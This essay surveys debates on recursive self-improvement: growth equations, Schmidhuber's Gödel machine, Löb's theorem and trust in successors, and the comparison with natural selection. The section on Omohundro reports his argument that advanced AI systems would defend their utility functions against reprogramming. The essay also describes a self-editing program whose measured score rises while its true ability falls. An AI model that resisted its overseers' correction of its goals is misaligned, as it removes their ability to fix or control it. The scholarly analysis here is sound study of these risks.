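An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Calculus is the standard example. Yudkowsky contrasted this with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. They never evolve general addition because the special cases already cover nearly everything they need. The closest thing to an insight in biology may be the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, which can make far more kinds of protein than it made when it first evolved. Insights can lead to other insights, but they don't form a cycle, since nobody can repeat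 Newton's steps and get a second calculus that is twice as powerful.

### Recursion as a change to an equation

To show what recursion adds, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and says he is benefiting from recursion because he has used past earnings to raise his rate of earning. His total earnings after t years were 100,000t dollars and are now 100,500t, so they still grow linearly, only slightly faster.

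Yudkowsky tests for a strong feedback loop by imagining that $10,000 falls from the sky and asking how it affects a friend's income in later years. If the friend buys exactly $100 of bonds every year, the windfall makes no lasting difference. If he always invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises his income, and investing part of that extra income raises it again. Investing 0.1 percent of all earnings would also count as recursion, but a very weak kind.

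Suppose he now has $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent interest and reinvests 80 percent of the interest. His holding y grows each year by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 of its current value. In symbols, with dy/dt standing for the rate at which y grows,

dy/dt = 0.04y, so y = 100,000 × e^(0.04t).

After 50 years he has about $739,000. If he had spent all the interest, he would still have $100,000.

Yudkowsky's general rule is to take a curve of improvement over time, y = F(t), and replace it with dy/dt = F(y), so that progress depends on earlier progress instead of elapsed time. The rule is loose because the units of F can change. In the bond example, F first gives a total in dollars and then gives dollars per year. A straight line y = At becomes y = e^(At), but the first A is a yearly income and the second is an interest rate. The friend's old salary doesn't determine the 4 percent rate. In this example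 the rule shows how reinvestment changes the shape of a curve, but someone has to find the rate of return separately.

In Yampolskiy's example, an optimising compiler speeds up other programs. If it runs on its own code, the new version works faster but makes the same changes to other programs as before, so a second pass over its own code finds nothing more to improve.

Yudkowsky considered one exception, a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried everything, so a faster version would get further. If the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, and each later gain is proportional to the extra work it can do, the second pass brings the total to 24 percent and the third to 24.8 percent, and the total never passes 25 percent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2. This compiler does improve its ability to improve itself, but too little to keep getting much faster.

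### Engineers who use chips and engineers who run on them

Tyler had argued that the computer industry was already recursive because engineers use computers to design better computers. Yudkowsky applied the windfall test to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months or so (he used the name loosely, for computing speed as well). He guessed that the doubling time would rise to about 19 months if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to use computers from 1998, and fall to about 17 months if someone gave them sealed computers from 2018. He thought faster computers would not help much because Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on the computers its engineers used.

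He then supposed that the engineers themselves, and the rest of the economy, ran as software on the chips they designed, and that their robotic hands and sensors sped up to match. When the chips get twice as fast, the engineers do two years of thinking in one calendar year. In suitable units, let the speed of computers be s = F(t) = e^t when people of constant speed do the research. Yudkowsky assumed that what really drives this curve is the amount of time that researchers experience, which he called subjective time. For ordinary people that is the same as calendar time. For engineers running on their own chips, subjective time y builds up at a rate equal to the speed of the chips:

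dy/dt = F(y) = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t),

where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. The speed of the chips is then 1/(C − t). It is 1 when one unit of time remains before C, 10 when a tenth remains and 100 when a hundredth remains. At time C it is infinite.

This is a continuous version of the argument about shrinking doubling times that Chalmers traced to Solomonoff. If the first doubling takes 18 months, the series of doublings ends after 36 months. If the engineers benefit from every small gain immediately, it ends after about 26 months. Yudkowsky did not believe in the infinity either, but he took it as a sign of how much the shape of the curve had changed.

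The same equation can include obstacles. Suppose the engineers start at normal human speed in 2008, and chips stop improving from 2020 to 2030 as the engineers experience time. By the start of that period, their speed has doubled eight times, so they think 256 times as fast as in 2008 and the ten years of stagnation last about two weeks on the calendar.

In the windfall test, if someone delivered chips from six doublings ahead, Intel's human engineers would gain something, but the engineers who run as software would immediately work 64 times as fast. The main difference between using a computer and running on one is that a human engineer with a faster computer still spends most of the day thinking at the old speed.

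Yudkowsky had invited anyone from Intel to correct him, and a commenter named Jed, who had worked there, did. Jed explained that engineers simulate a chip's physics to find its slowest paths, and that better simulations let them design closer to the limits. He guessed that computers from ten years in the future could make design cycles hundreds of times faster. He cautiously assumed no gain for the manufacturing methods that make transistors smaller, because they depend on physical experiments. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known chip design relied so heavily on simulations.

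Jed's comments weaken the Intel example but don't remove the distinction. The feedback from computers to chip design was evidently stronger than Yudkowsky had thought. But faster design alone would not have put more transistors on a chip, so Jed's estimate doesn't show that Moore's Law would have run much faster.

### When returns are low

The rule produces an explosion only for some curves. These are the results for four choices of F, with constants left out where they don't matter:

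| Original curve F(t) | Recursive equation | A solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| √t | dy/dt = √y | y = t²/4 | Keeps speeding up, never infinite |
| t | dy/dt = y | y = e^t | Exponential growth |
| t² | dy/dt = y² | y = 1/(C − t) | Infinite at time C |
| e^t | dy/dt = e^y | y = −ln(C − t) | Infinite at time C |

In the comments, Yudkowsky remarked that if returns are sublinear, the recursive version will be slower than the original. This is wrong for √t, except at the start. If ordinary researchers produce computers of speed √t, the speed is 1 at time 1, 2 at time 4 and 4 at time 16. If the researchers run on those computers, the speed is √y, which equals t/2, so it is 0.5 at time 1, 2 at time 4 and 8 at time 16. The recursive version is slower at first because computers with a speed below 1 make the researchers slower than ordinary people. It catches up at time 4 and is faster after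 that.

More generally, if F keeps rising and the researchers ever exceed normal speed, they will eventually have done more research than ordinary people could have done by the same date. The recursive version stays behind only if they never exceed normal speed, as in the solution y = 0 to the √t equation, where the researchers start at zero speed and never do any work. Yudkowsky was right that low returns prevent an explosion, but they don't make recursion worse than no recursion. He expected real systems to either stall or explode, with little chance of anything in between.

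### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied that "recursive" could mean two things. If it means accelerating growth, it is an open question whether people who research how to speed themselves up are an example. If it means a loop in which each factor helps the next one grow, it is an open question whether the loop accelerates. The compiler whose gains stop at 25 percent is a loop that does not accelerate. Someone who shows that a process is recursive in the second sense therefore still has to argue that it accelerates.

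Yudkowsky rejected both meanings and said that adding a recursion means replacing F(t) with F(y). Hanson answered that a system would then either have a recursion or not, so it made no sense for Yudkowsky to call Douglas Engelbart "not recursive enough". Engelbart was the engineer whose team invented the computer mouse and showed it to the public in 1968. He had planned for his team to build tools that would help it build better tools. Hanson saw this as a near-ideal test of rapid self-improvement, and it had failed. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

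Yudkowsky explained this by guessing that a computer gave people an advantage of about 10 percent on some problems, which was not enough to speed up the next round of tools by much. Hanson found it hard to believe that modern office workers were only 10 percent more productive than those of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that the relevant gain was the part that went into making better tools, and that most office work contributed nothing to that.

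Yudkowsky then redescribed recursion as a difference between two versions of a system, rather than something true or false of a single system. For Intel, the question was whether much better computers would speed up its work tremendously or only slightly. Hanson asked where the line between the two lay, and doubted that anyone could define it outside a very simple model. Yudkowsky's own bond example suggests that there is no line, since investing 0.1 percent and investing 80 percent differ only in degree. The METR researchers avoided this problem by measuring the strength of the feedback.

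Hanson also complained that the chip model was "extremely stark" and left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. A textbook growth model includes workers, equipment, the share of output saved to buy more equipment, and the rate at which equipment wears out. In such a model, adding equipment without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. In the chip model, only the researchers' speed changes. Yudkowsky conceded that in reality people would also use cheaper computing to run more researchers, or would pay extra for faster ones.

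The number of researchers affects the equation itself. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that Intel had put exponentially more hours of research into successive generations of chips, so a team of constant size did not produce the curve e^t. If, to use invented numbers, research effort doubled every 36 months while chip speed doubled every 18, then each doubling of total effort brought a fourfold rise in speed, and speed grew as the square of total effort. For a constant team running on its own chips, the equation becomes dy/dt = y² instead of dy/dt = e^y, which still reaches infinity in a finite time. If effort had doubled as quickly as speed, growth would have been exponential. Yudkowsky believed that computing power had in fact doubled faster than investment, which favours an explosion, though a less extreme one than in his 2008 equation.

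The model also assumes that experiments speed up along with thought. In 2008 Yudkowsky had suggested a separate curve for sensors and robotic hands wherever those were the bottleneck. In 2013 he argued that instruments are not the bottleneck in most fields, because most laboratories close at night. If instruments were scarce, someone would keep them running while the researchers slept, as astronomers do with large telescopes. This is decent evidence about researchers who think at human speed, but researchers a hundred times faster might spend nearly all their time waiting for results.

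By then Yudkowsky no longer expected faster chips to matter much. He thought an AI would gain more from better algorithms, and would be more likely to spread to existing computers than to wait for a factory to build new ones. Moore's Law had supplied a measured curve for chips to put into the equation, but he had no such curve for algorithms that improve thinking, and he presented the size of the returns from them as an open problem.

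## The view that a program can choose its changes by proof or calculation

In Mahoney's duels, a program finds out whether a change is an improvement only by building the changed copy and competing against it. Yudkowsky expected a sophisticated AI to judge a new memory algorithm by how much it would help with other tasks, but he gave no procedure for working that out. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already published one in *Gödel Machines* (2003), which describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. It needs no population of competing copies, and it can reject a bad change without running it. A few years later Stephen Omohundro, another AI researcher, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would judge changes to itself by calculating how well they served its goals.

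### The Gödel machine step by step

Schmidhuber named the machine after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. The machine runs in discrete steps, in which it receives inputs, produces outputs and sometimes earns numerical rewards. Its designer supplies a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for the machine to maximise. This is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

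The initial software has two parts that share the computer's time. One part deals with the environment and can be any existing learning program, however mediocre. The other part searches for proofs. It starts from axioms, which are statements it may use without proving them, and these cover:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory
- what each action costs and which inputs count as rewards
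- whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be only a range of possibilities
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory
- the machine's own initial code
- the utility function.

A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own source code.

The search then goes as follows:

1. The machine runs many small programs that write proofs. Their instructions let them add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record something the machine has just observed, so they cannot write an invalid step.
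2. A small program can also write a candidate called *switchprog*, which may replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.
3. The machine checks whether the proof has reached a "target theorem", which states that running *switchprog* at a particular time has higher utility than not running it.
4. If it has, and there is still time, the machine runs *switchprog*. Otherwise it goes on searching.

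Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among small programs, giving shorter ones a larger share. If there are ten possible instructions, a program five instructions long gets about one part in 100,000 of the time. If that program produces the proof, the search takes at most about 400,000 times as long as running the program alone. This factor is the same for easy and hard proofs, so computer scientists call the search optimal up to a constant. But if the program is ten instructions longer, the factor is ten billion times larger. Schmidhuber pointed out that the machine can rewrite its searcher to reduce such delays, though it must first find a proof with the slow searcher.

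### What the optimality theorem covers

If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The utility of not switching therefore includes the value of anything the search would later find. Schmidhuber used this to prove that, if the axioms are consistent, every switch is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has higher utility than waiting for an alternative.

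Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns one point an hour. Rewrite A would earn two points an hour but delete the proof searcher. The machine can prove that another hour of searching will produce rewrite B, which earns three points an hour. Installing A now would earn 200 points, while waiting for B would earn 1 + 99 × 3 = 298, so there is no valid proof in favour of A and the machine waits. With an hour and a half left, A would earn 3 points and waiting would earn only 2.5, so the machine should install A. In Schmidhuber's own example, a hungry agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. The agent can prove that leaving now is better than first working out the perfect route.

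In the theorem, a rewrite is "globally optimal" only compared with what this particular searcher would have found from its particular axioms. Much better programs may exist that the searcher would never reach. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find anything to change.

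The design does meet Yudkowsky's requirement that the improving process can itself be improved. The searcher can prove that a faster searcher would be better and then install the faster one. Schmidhuber argued that this also removes the need for a separate level that improves the improver, because the proof for a rewrite must account for that rewrite's effect on all later ones.

### A rewrite that passes and one that the machine misses

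Suppose a machine earns one point each time it adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a given n. Its initial program adds them one at a time, which takes 1,000 steps per answer. A candidate rewrite uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 and takes 10 steps. Installing any rewrite takes 500 steps, and the machine has a million steps left.

The machine would earn 1,000 points without the rewrite and (1,000,000 − 500)/10 = 99,950 with it. To prove the target theorem, the machine must also prove that waiting for a better rewrite would not earn more. If the hardware axioms imply that reading a question and writing an answer takes at least 10 steps, no later rewrite can be faster, and each step of delay loses about a tenth of a point. The machine can then prove that the formula is correct, count the steps and switch. It can also delete its proof searcher at the same time, since it has nothing left to improve.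 Schmidhuber noted that some environments reward a machine for "becoming dumb" in this way.

Suppose the designer has also promised an enormous prize for a proof that 0 = 1 from the machine's own axioms, and the initial program spends half its time looking for one. If the axioms are consistent, the search can't succeed, and dropping it would double the machine's output. But to prove that the search will never succeed, the machine would have to prove that its axioms are consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the machine keeps looking. If the machine had a limited lifetime, it would only have to prove that the search will fail within that time. The obvious way to do that is to check everything the search would try, which saves no time.

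Such cases did not worry Schmidhuber, because if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong here, since a human programmer who knew that nobody has ever found a contradiction in arithmetic would delete the search at once, without a proof. Schmidhuber also answered that a machine can prove statements about expected utility when it is uncertain. This helps with uncertainty about the environment, but the standard axioms of probability give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so they don't let the machine treat the consistency of its axioms as merely likely.

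Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that any fixed proof-checking test misses infinitely many improvements. They considered programs that score 1 if they eventually output 1 on a certain input and 0 if they don't. A new program is an improvement if it scores 1 and the old one scores 0. Running the new program will eventually confirm a score of 1, but no general method can confirm that the old program will never output 1. A procedure could list every improvement that has a proof by going through all possible proofs in turn, but no procedure can list every improvement, so some must lack proofs. There must be infinitely many of these, because someone could add a finite number to the list by hand.

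Running both programs under a time limit avoids this problem but creates another. Moser and colleagues described a series of programs that must answer, say, ten questions. The first program can answer all ten correctly but is too slow to answer any within the time limit, so it scores 0. Each new version answers one more question quickly and gets another one wrong. After five versions, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of questions the program would get right given enough time has fallen from ten to five. A later check with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Later projects named after Schmidhuber's machine mostly accepted this kind of risk. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes self-editing programs that also rely on software engineering benchmarks.

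### Whether the machine meets Mahoney's request

In June 2008 Mahoney wanted agents that improve by a test they choose themselves, without outside advice. The Gödel machine runs the test itself and needs no one else to approve the result, but it doesn't choose the test. In *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, Schmidhuber described the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function", where the user is the designer.

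The machine may later rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Another of Schmidhuber's papers, *Gödel Machines*, addresses the common question of whether the machine could adopt a bogus function that promises big rewards for nothing. It couldn't, because such a change would have no value under the present function. Every later goal therefore traces back to the original one.

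The machine easily satisfies Mahoney's looser September version, in which agents only had to understand a goal and measure their progress towards it. It may or may not satisfy his ban on outside information, depending on its task. A robot that searches for hidden fuel depots, one of Schmidhuber's examples, needs observations that were not available at the start, while a machine that only has to settle a mathematical conjecture as fast as possible does not. Mahoney had also asked for a simulation, but Schmidhuber's paper contains a design and theorems rather than results from a running machine.

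Mahoney had also argued that a parent can't find out how a more complex child will turn out without building it. Schmidhuber's machine only has to prove which of two options has the higher utility, which doesn't require a full prediction. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is clearly worth the few steps the change takes. Similarly, programmers could not have predicted the moves of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997. *Vingean reflection* explains that people could still conclude from the way it searched that it was trying to win and was good at it. The article's title refers to such abstract reasoning about a mind whose exact choices one can't predict. This reasoning causes problems when the successor acts on proofs.

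### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It can't check every action the successor will take, so it would need a general argument: the successor acts only when T proves that an action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.

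The agent can't prove the middle step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T proves "if T proves S, then S" only if it also proves S. The proof starts from the assumption that T proves □S → S, where □S means "T proves S".

1. Gödel's methods produce a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to □L → S.
2. If T proves L, it proves □L → S. It can also verify its own proof of L, which gives □L, and so it proves S. T can formalise this reasoning, so it proves □L → □S.
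3. Together with □S → S, this gives □L → S.
4. That is L itself. So T proves L, therefore □L, and therefore S.

An agent that could prove the middle step for every statement could prove anything, including that 0 = 1 and that every action is safe, so its proofs would be useless.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to chains of agents in 2013. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they showed that an agent can prove its successor's system consistent only if that system is weaker than its own. The first agent could start with ten extra axioms, each stating that arithmetic plus the earlier axioms is consistent. Each generation would then have to drop one, and none would remain after ten generations. The agents would be able to prove less with each generation, although the process was meant to improve their reasoning.

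The obstacle can affect a Gödel machine too. If a rewrite leaves the proof searcher running, the value of the rewrite depends partly on later rewrites, which the machine will accept because it has proved them useful. To count on those being real improvements, it has to trust its own future proofs. The machine that answers sums avoids the problem only because it deletes its searcher. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, presented reliable reasoning about future versions as one part of making an intelligence explosion safe. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the former Singularity Institute.)

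One way around the obstacle, mentioned in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), is to restrict which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. Nada Amin built a small system on similar lines, described in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026). It is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and it accepts a change to its own rules only with a proof, verified by the proof checker Lean, that the change preserves what the interpreter could already do. The system accepted a rule that lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a rule that would double every numerical result. The standard for accepting changes can itself change, but only with the approval of a checkpoint one level higher, and users still have to trust the proof checker underneath, which is a protected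 level by Yudkowsky's definition. The Gödel machine requires proof that a change is useful, whereas the proofs in Amin's system show only that it does no damage to existing behaviour.

Other researchers changed what an agent has to prove. An agent could accept a successor once it has proved that the successor will have a safety proof for every action it takes. A human designer who believes that T is reliable can then conclude that those actions are safe. This may be enough for the designer, but the agent itself never establishes that its successor is safe.

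*Paradoxes of rational agency* makes a related change by adding a predicate to the logic for what a reasoner is entitled to assert. An agent then only has to show that its successor's actions are assertibly safe, which is a weaker requirement than proving them safe. The difficulty also arises outside formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for the same reason once agents can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements.

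Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid this problem altogether. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results. Its simplest agent chooses a single plan that covers every situation it might meet. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only outward behaviour affects utility, the agent never has a reason to prefer the self-modifying plan.

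Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because an agent that plans everything at once never has to trust a later self. An agent that makes one decision at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose a button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that its other choice is green, it will press red. Demski and colleagues had to assume that such problems don't arise, and they wrote that their theorems have a long way to go before they offer much practical advice. The results also apply to an agent with no reason to change, whereas a self-improving program rewrites itself mainly because its thinking time is limited.

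### Omohundro's argument about goals

Schmidhuber built goal protection into his design, whereas Omohundro predicted that it would appear whether or not anyone designed it. Omohundro presented the argument in a talk in November 2007 and gave it in full in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He defined a self-improving system as one that has a model of its own program, programming language, hardware and logic, and can reason about changes to any part of itself.

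Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced system that chooses actions to further its goals will try to improve itself, because the improvement helps with those goals for the rest of its existence. It will then find that inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, a system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley would drive in circles, using up petrol and time for no benefit. A theorem in economics shows that an agent free of all such weaknesses acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Since writing the utility function down explicitly takes few resources and rules out circular preferences, Omohundro expected advanced systems to do so.

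A system with a utility function uses it to judge every action, including changing the function itself. Suppose a machine values only future chess wins and expects 1,000 of them. If someone reprogrammed it to value Go, it might never win another chess game. The new version would not count that as a loss, but the present version makes the decision, and its utility function rates the change very poorly. Omohundro concluded that almost all such systems would defend their utility functions, except in some obscure cases where the function refers to itself.

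The part about protecting goals is more convincing than the part about acquiring them. An agent with circular preferences loses only if it meets the choices that exploit them. Omohundro replied that a self-improving system will consider anything it might face in future, which presumes a good deal of foresight. The driver could also break the circle by dropping any one of the three preferences, and each choice leaves a different favourite city. So a system's final utility function may depend on how it made its preferences consistent as well as on its original preferences. Omohundro had a similar concern, and warned that if designers don't choose the utility function at the start, the system will choose one for itself.

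A motive to preserve a goal also doesn't guarantee success. The program whose measured score rises while its real performance falls never decides to change its goal. A system that can't fully trust a successor may best protect its goal by not building one.

Evolution has no counterpart to this protection. If slower wolves begin to leave more cubs, the population can become slower even though selection once favored speed. Omohundro noted that evolution "only fixes the bugs that are currently being exploited", which is why people can be sensible in situations their ancestors often met and irrational in new ones. A greyhound breeder does have a goal, but his dogs do nothing to preserve it if he starts breeding for gentleness instead of speed.

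## Whether self-improvement differs in kind from natural selection

Tim Tyler, who had told Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself, also thought that evolution had been using intelligence for millions of years. In the comments on Overcoming Bias in December 2008, he gave the example of sexual selection, which depends on success in getting mates. When an animal with a brain chooses its mate, its brain helps determine what the next generation's brains will be like. If Tyler was right, a program that redesigns itself would be continuing an old process, and Yudkowsky had exaggerated the contrast with natural selection.

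### Brains that select brains

*A Review of Sexual Selection and Human Evolution* (1998) credits Darwin with recognising that the agents of sexual selection are the brains and bodies of rivals and possible mates, rather than unfeeling features of a habitat. A female who watches several males and picks one is judging them, whereas no judgment is involved when a hard winter kills slow wolves.

Tyler, in the undated talk *Self-Directed Evolution*, distinguished two ways intelligence can affect evolution. It can influence which variants persist, which he called intelligent selection, or how variants arise, which he called intelligent mutation. He thought intelligent selection was common, giving the examples of females that get males to display and compare them, and males that decide when to fight a rival and when to run. In the 2008 comments he added that animals create tests as well as apply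 them, since a demanding courtship dance can reveal that a male has parasites.

Tyler considered intelligent mutation mostly new, but he saw a slow precedent in the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour changes which genes are useful. His example was birds that learn to open milk bottles. Once the habit spreads, selection favours birds that digest milk well, so one bird's discovery eventually affects the genes of its species.

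Tyler illustrated how much people already rely on machines to think by imagining a woman who photographs an IQ test with her phone, sends the pictures to a firm abroad that solves such tests, and gets an absurdly high score within twenty minutes. He also thought Yudkowsky had looked for feedback too narrowly when he asked what Intel's chips did for Intel's engineers, because the chips also help programmers elsewhere write tools that those engineers later use.

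In another undated essay, *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argued that Good's explosion requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own method, not an ultraintelligent machine. He thought people and their machines together already form such a system, so self-improvement has already begun. He expected programs to take over more and more of the programming, and people to review the code less and less often as they came to trust it.

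Tyler cited, as evidence that the process is old, an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms 550 million years ago. A feedback loop could produce this exponential growth, but so could mutations that make a brain a few percent larger or smaller, if selection favours the larger ones, whatever the animals do with their brains. Moravec's doubling time is also constant, so it gives no sign that more intelligent animals evolved faster.

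### The replies in 2008

Yudkowsky thought the argument about mates was silly and answered it with a caricature in which a cavewoman falls in love with a caveman because she foresees that a slight mutation in his visual cortex, useless in itself, will make later, useful mutations possible. No real animal chooses a mate this way. He concluded that sexual selection only adds pressure on particular traits, and that it often makes evolution even less sensible by favouring traits that do an animal no other good.

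Ben Jones, another commenter, gave an example from Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker*, in which the females of a bird species prefer large tails until the males can barely fly away from predators. Jones accepted that choosing intelligent partners might form some kind of loop, but he was sure its k was below 1, meaning each improvement would lead to less than one further improvement on average.

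A third commenter pointed out that choosing a mate differs from designing one. A woman in prehistory could choose only among the men available to her, and she could not use her insight to make a substantially better one. People also chose partners for traits besides intelligence, such as being funny or seeming faithful, and those preferences do not select for the ability to design brains.

Tyler replied that nobody had claimed mate choice determines which mutations occur. He denied that the choices were arbitrary, since females often prefer traits that reflect health, and he said that a failed prediction is still a prediction.

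Research on primates gives Tyler's premise some support. According to *Is the Brain Another Object of Sexual Desire?*, brain size in primates correlates mainly with the complexity of their social lives, though recent work also links it to their mating systems. Tyler could use the social explanation too, because an animal that has to outwit its companions lives in an environment made partly of other brains.

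The foresight in Tyler's examples does not extend to evolution itself. A female who chooses a healthy mate may in effect be predicting that her young will survive, but she isn't predicting what a thousand generations of such choices will do to the brain. Tyler partly conceded this when he compared evolution to a crowd, which may behave stupidly although its members are intelligent. He was less cautious in *Evolution Sees!*, where he argued that many individuals together usually predict events better than any one of them. That is often true when they are all predicting the same thing, but each squirrel predicts only its own winter, and combining those predictions would not show how squirrels will evolve.

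### How evolution changes its own search

A stronger argument for continuity comes from the biology of evolvability, which is a population's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use. Several of the features that determine this capacity have themselves evolved.

Evolution can change the rate of mutation. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, report that the initial copying of DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong. In animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, proofreading and repair reduce the rate to about one in ten billion or less. The molecules that correct these errors evolved, and they affect how much new variation each generation contains. Mutations can also raise the rate. A gene that causes mutations elsewhere may spread along with a useful mutation it happened to cause.

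Sex also changes the search by combining mutations that arose in different animals. Suppose one wolf has a mutation for sharper hearing and an unrelated wolf has one for stronger legs. The two can have pups that inherit both. If wolves reproduced without sex, no wolf would have both until one of the two families acquired the second mutation by chance.

Development, the process by which genes build a body, also affects how often mutations are useful. Suppose separate genes control the length of a wolf's left and right legs, and one pup in 1,000 has a mutation that lengthens the legs on a given side. Only one pup in a million has longer legs on both sides, and pups with longer legs on just one side run badly. If a single gene comes to control both sides, one pup in 1,000 has longer legs that match. That gene could spread because it makes wolves more symmetrical, but it also makes later changes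 in leg length far more likely to be useful.

Watson (2017), in *Intelligent design without a creator?*, used computer models to connect this kind of change with learning. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) explains that selection changes the regulatory links between genes in whatever direction increases fitness, much as a neural network learns by strengthening or weakening the links between its units in whatever direction increases reward. Evolution can therefore get better at evolving, as a network gets better at solving problems, without any thinking ahead. Because the result comes from models, it is stronger evidence that this can happen than of how often it has.

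Baum was right to say in 2006 that evolution evolves to evolve better. In *Life's Story Continues* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that changes that improve evolution itself are rare, and that most of the historical record consists of one innovation making others possible.

Ordinary innovations can't always be told apart from those that speed up later evolution. A commenter on *Life's Story Continues* suggested that the cell's immediate advantage was probably just that it kept chemicals from drifting away, which would make it an ordinary innovation. But the cell also sped up later evolution, though evolution did not plan this, because genes enclosed together can no longer prosper so easily at one another's expense. In a passage that *Sexual selection as a mesa optimizer* quotes, Dawkins similarly explained genes for sex, and for the exchange of pieces between chromosomes, by what they do for their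 own copies.

A change to how evolution works usually survives only if its benefits outweigh its harms from the beginning, which limits what natural selection can produce. For example, a mutation might lower the number of surviving young by 1 percent in each of 500 generations and then make the whole lineage far more adaptable. If one wolf in 100 carries it at the start, only about one in 15,000 will carry it when the benefit arrives, and in a small population it will probably have disappeared. A programmer, by contrast, can spend a year on a new programming language that brings no benefit until the year is over. A self-improving program that understood its own code could also work on changes that only help later.

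### Four questions in one

Robin Hanson remarked in the comments that one can describe a new thing as completely new or as another case of something familiar, depending on which features one emphasises. In the 2008 debate, people emphasised at least four:

- **The test:** who or what decides which version survives?
- **The changes:** do they arise blindly, or does someone foresee their effects?
- **The method:** does the way of making improvements itself change?
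- **Information:** does anything enter from outside after the process starts?

A process can be like natural selection in one respect and unlike it in another. Plant breeders sometimes use radiation to cause mutations, which are random, as in natural selection, but the breeders choose which plants to keep. A genetic engineer might do the opposite by designing a grass and releasing it in the wild, where drought and insects would determine whether it survives.

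| Process | Who sets the test | How changes arise | Does the method change? | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No one; survival depends on the surroundings, including rivals and mates | Blindly | Yes, slowly and as a side effect | Yes, from the environment |
| Breeding | The breeder | Mostly blindly, though the breeder picks the pairs | Only if the breeder learns better methods | Yes, from watching the animals |
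| Genetic algorithm | The programmer | Blindly | Not in its simple form | Only what the programmer built in |
| Mahoney's duels | The agents | Blindly | No | None |
| Gödel machine | The designer, though the machine applies it | With foresight, by proof | Yes, including the proof searcher | Depends on the task |
| Yudkowsky's seed AI | The programmers at first, later the AI's own goals | With foresight, though little at first | Yes, at every level | Yes |

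Tyler and Yudkowsky were largely arguing about different parts of the process. Tyler was right that brains have long been part of the test that changes must pass, and Yudkowsky was right that brains had almost no influence on which changes arose. Mahoney's duels and the seed AI were both called recursive self-improvement but have very little in common. The duels differ from natural selection mainly in who sets the test, which was the difference Mahoney cared about.

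Foresight is probably the difference that matters most in practice, but it comes in degrees. *Evolution Sees!* discusses the psychologist Donald Campbell's argument that even scientists are blind when they go beyond what they already know. Gary Cziko, who defended the same view, compared a scientist to someone feeling for a light switch in a dark room. Touching the wall narrows the search from three dimensions to two, and finding the strip of moulding leading to the switch narrows it to one. Tyler objected that "blind" normally means unable to see anything, whereas scientists are merely not omniscient.

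Whether self-improvement differs in kind from natural selection is mostly a dispute about wording, and it is more useful to ask how much of the search each process can skip. Suppose someone is searching a dark room with 100 positions along each of its three dimensions. Touching the wall cuts the search from a million positions to 10,000, and finding the moulding cuts it to 100. Similarly, a gene that controls the legs on both sides cuts the wait for a longer-legged wolf from a million births to a thousand. Evolution can therefore store something like knowledge about which changes are worth trying. But that knowledge reflects conditions that past wolves met, whereas an engineer can work out the effect of a part that nobody has built.

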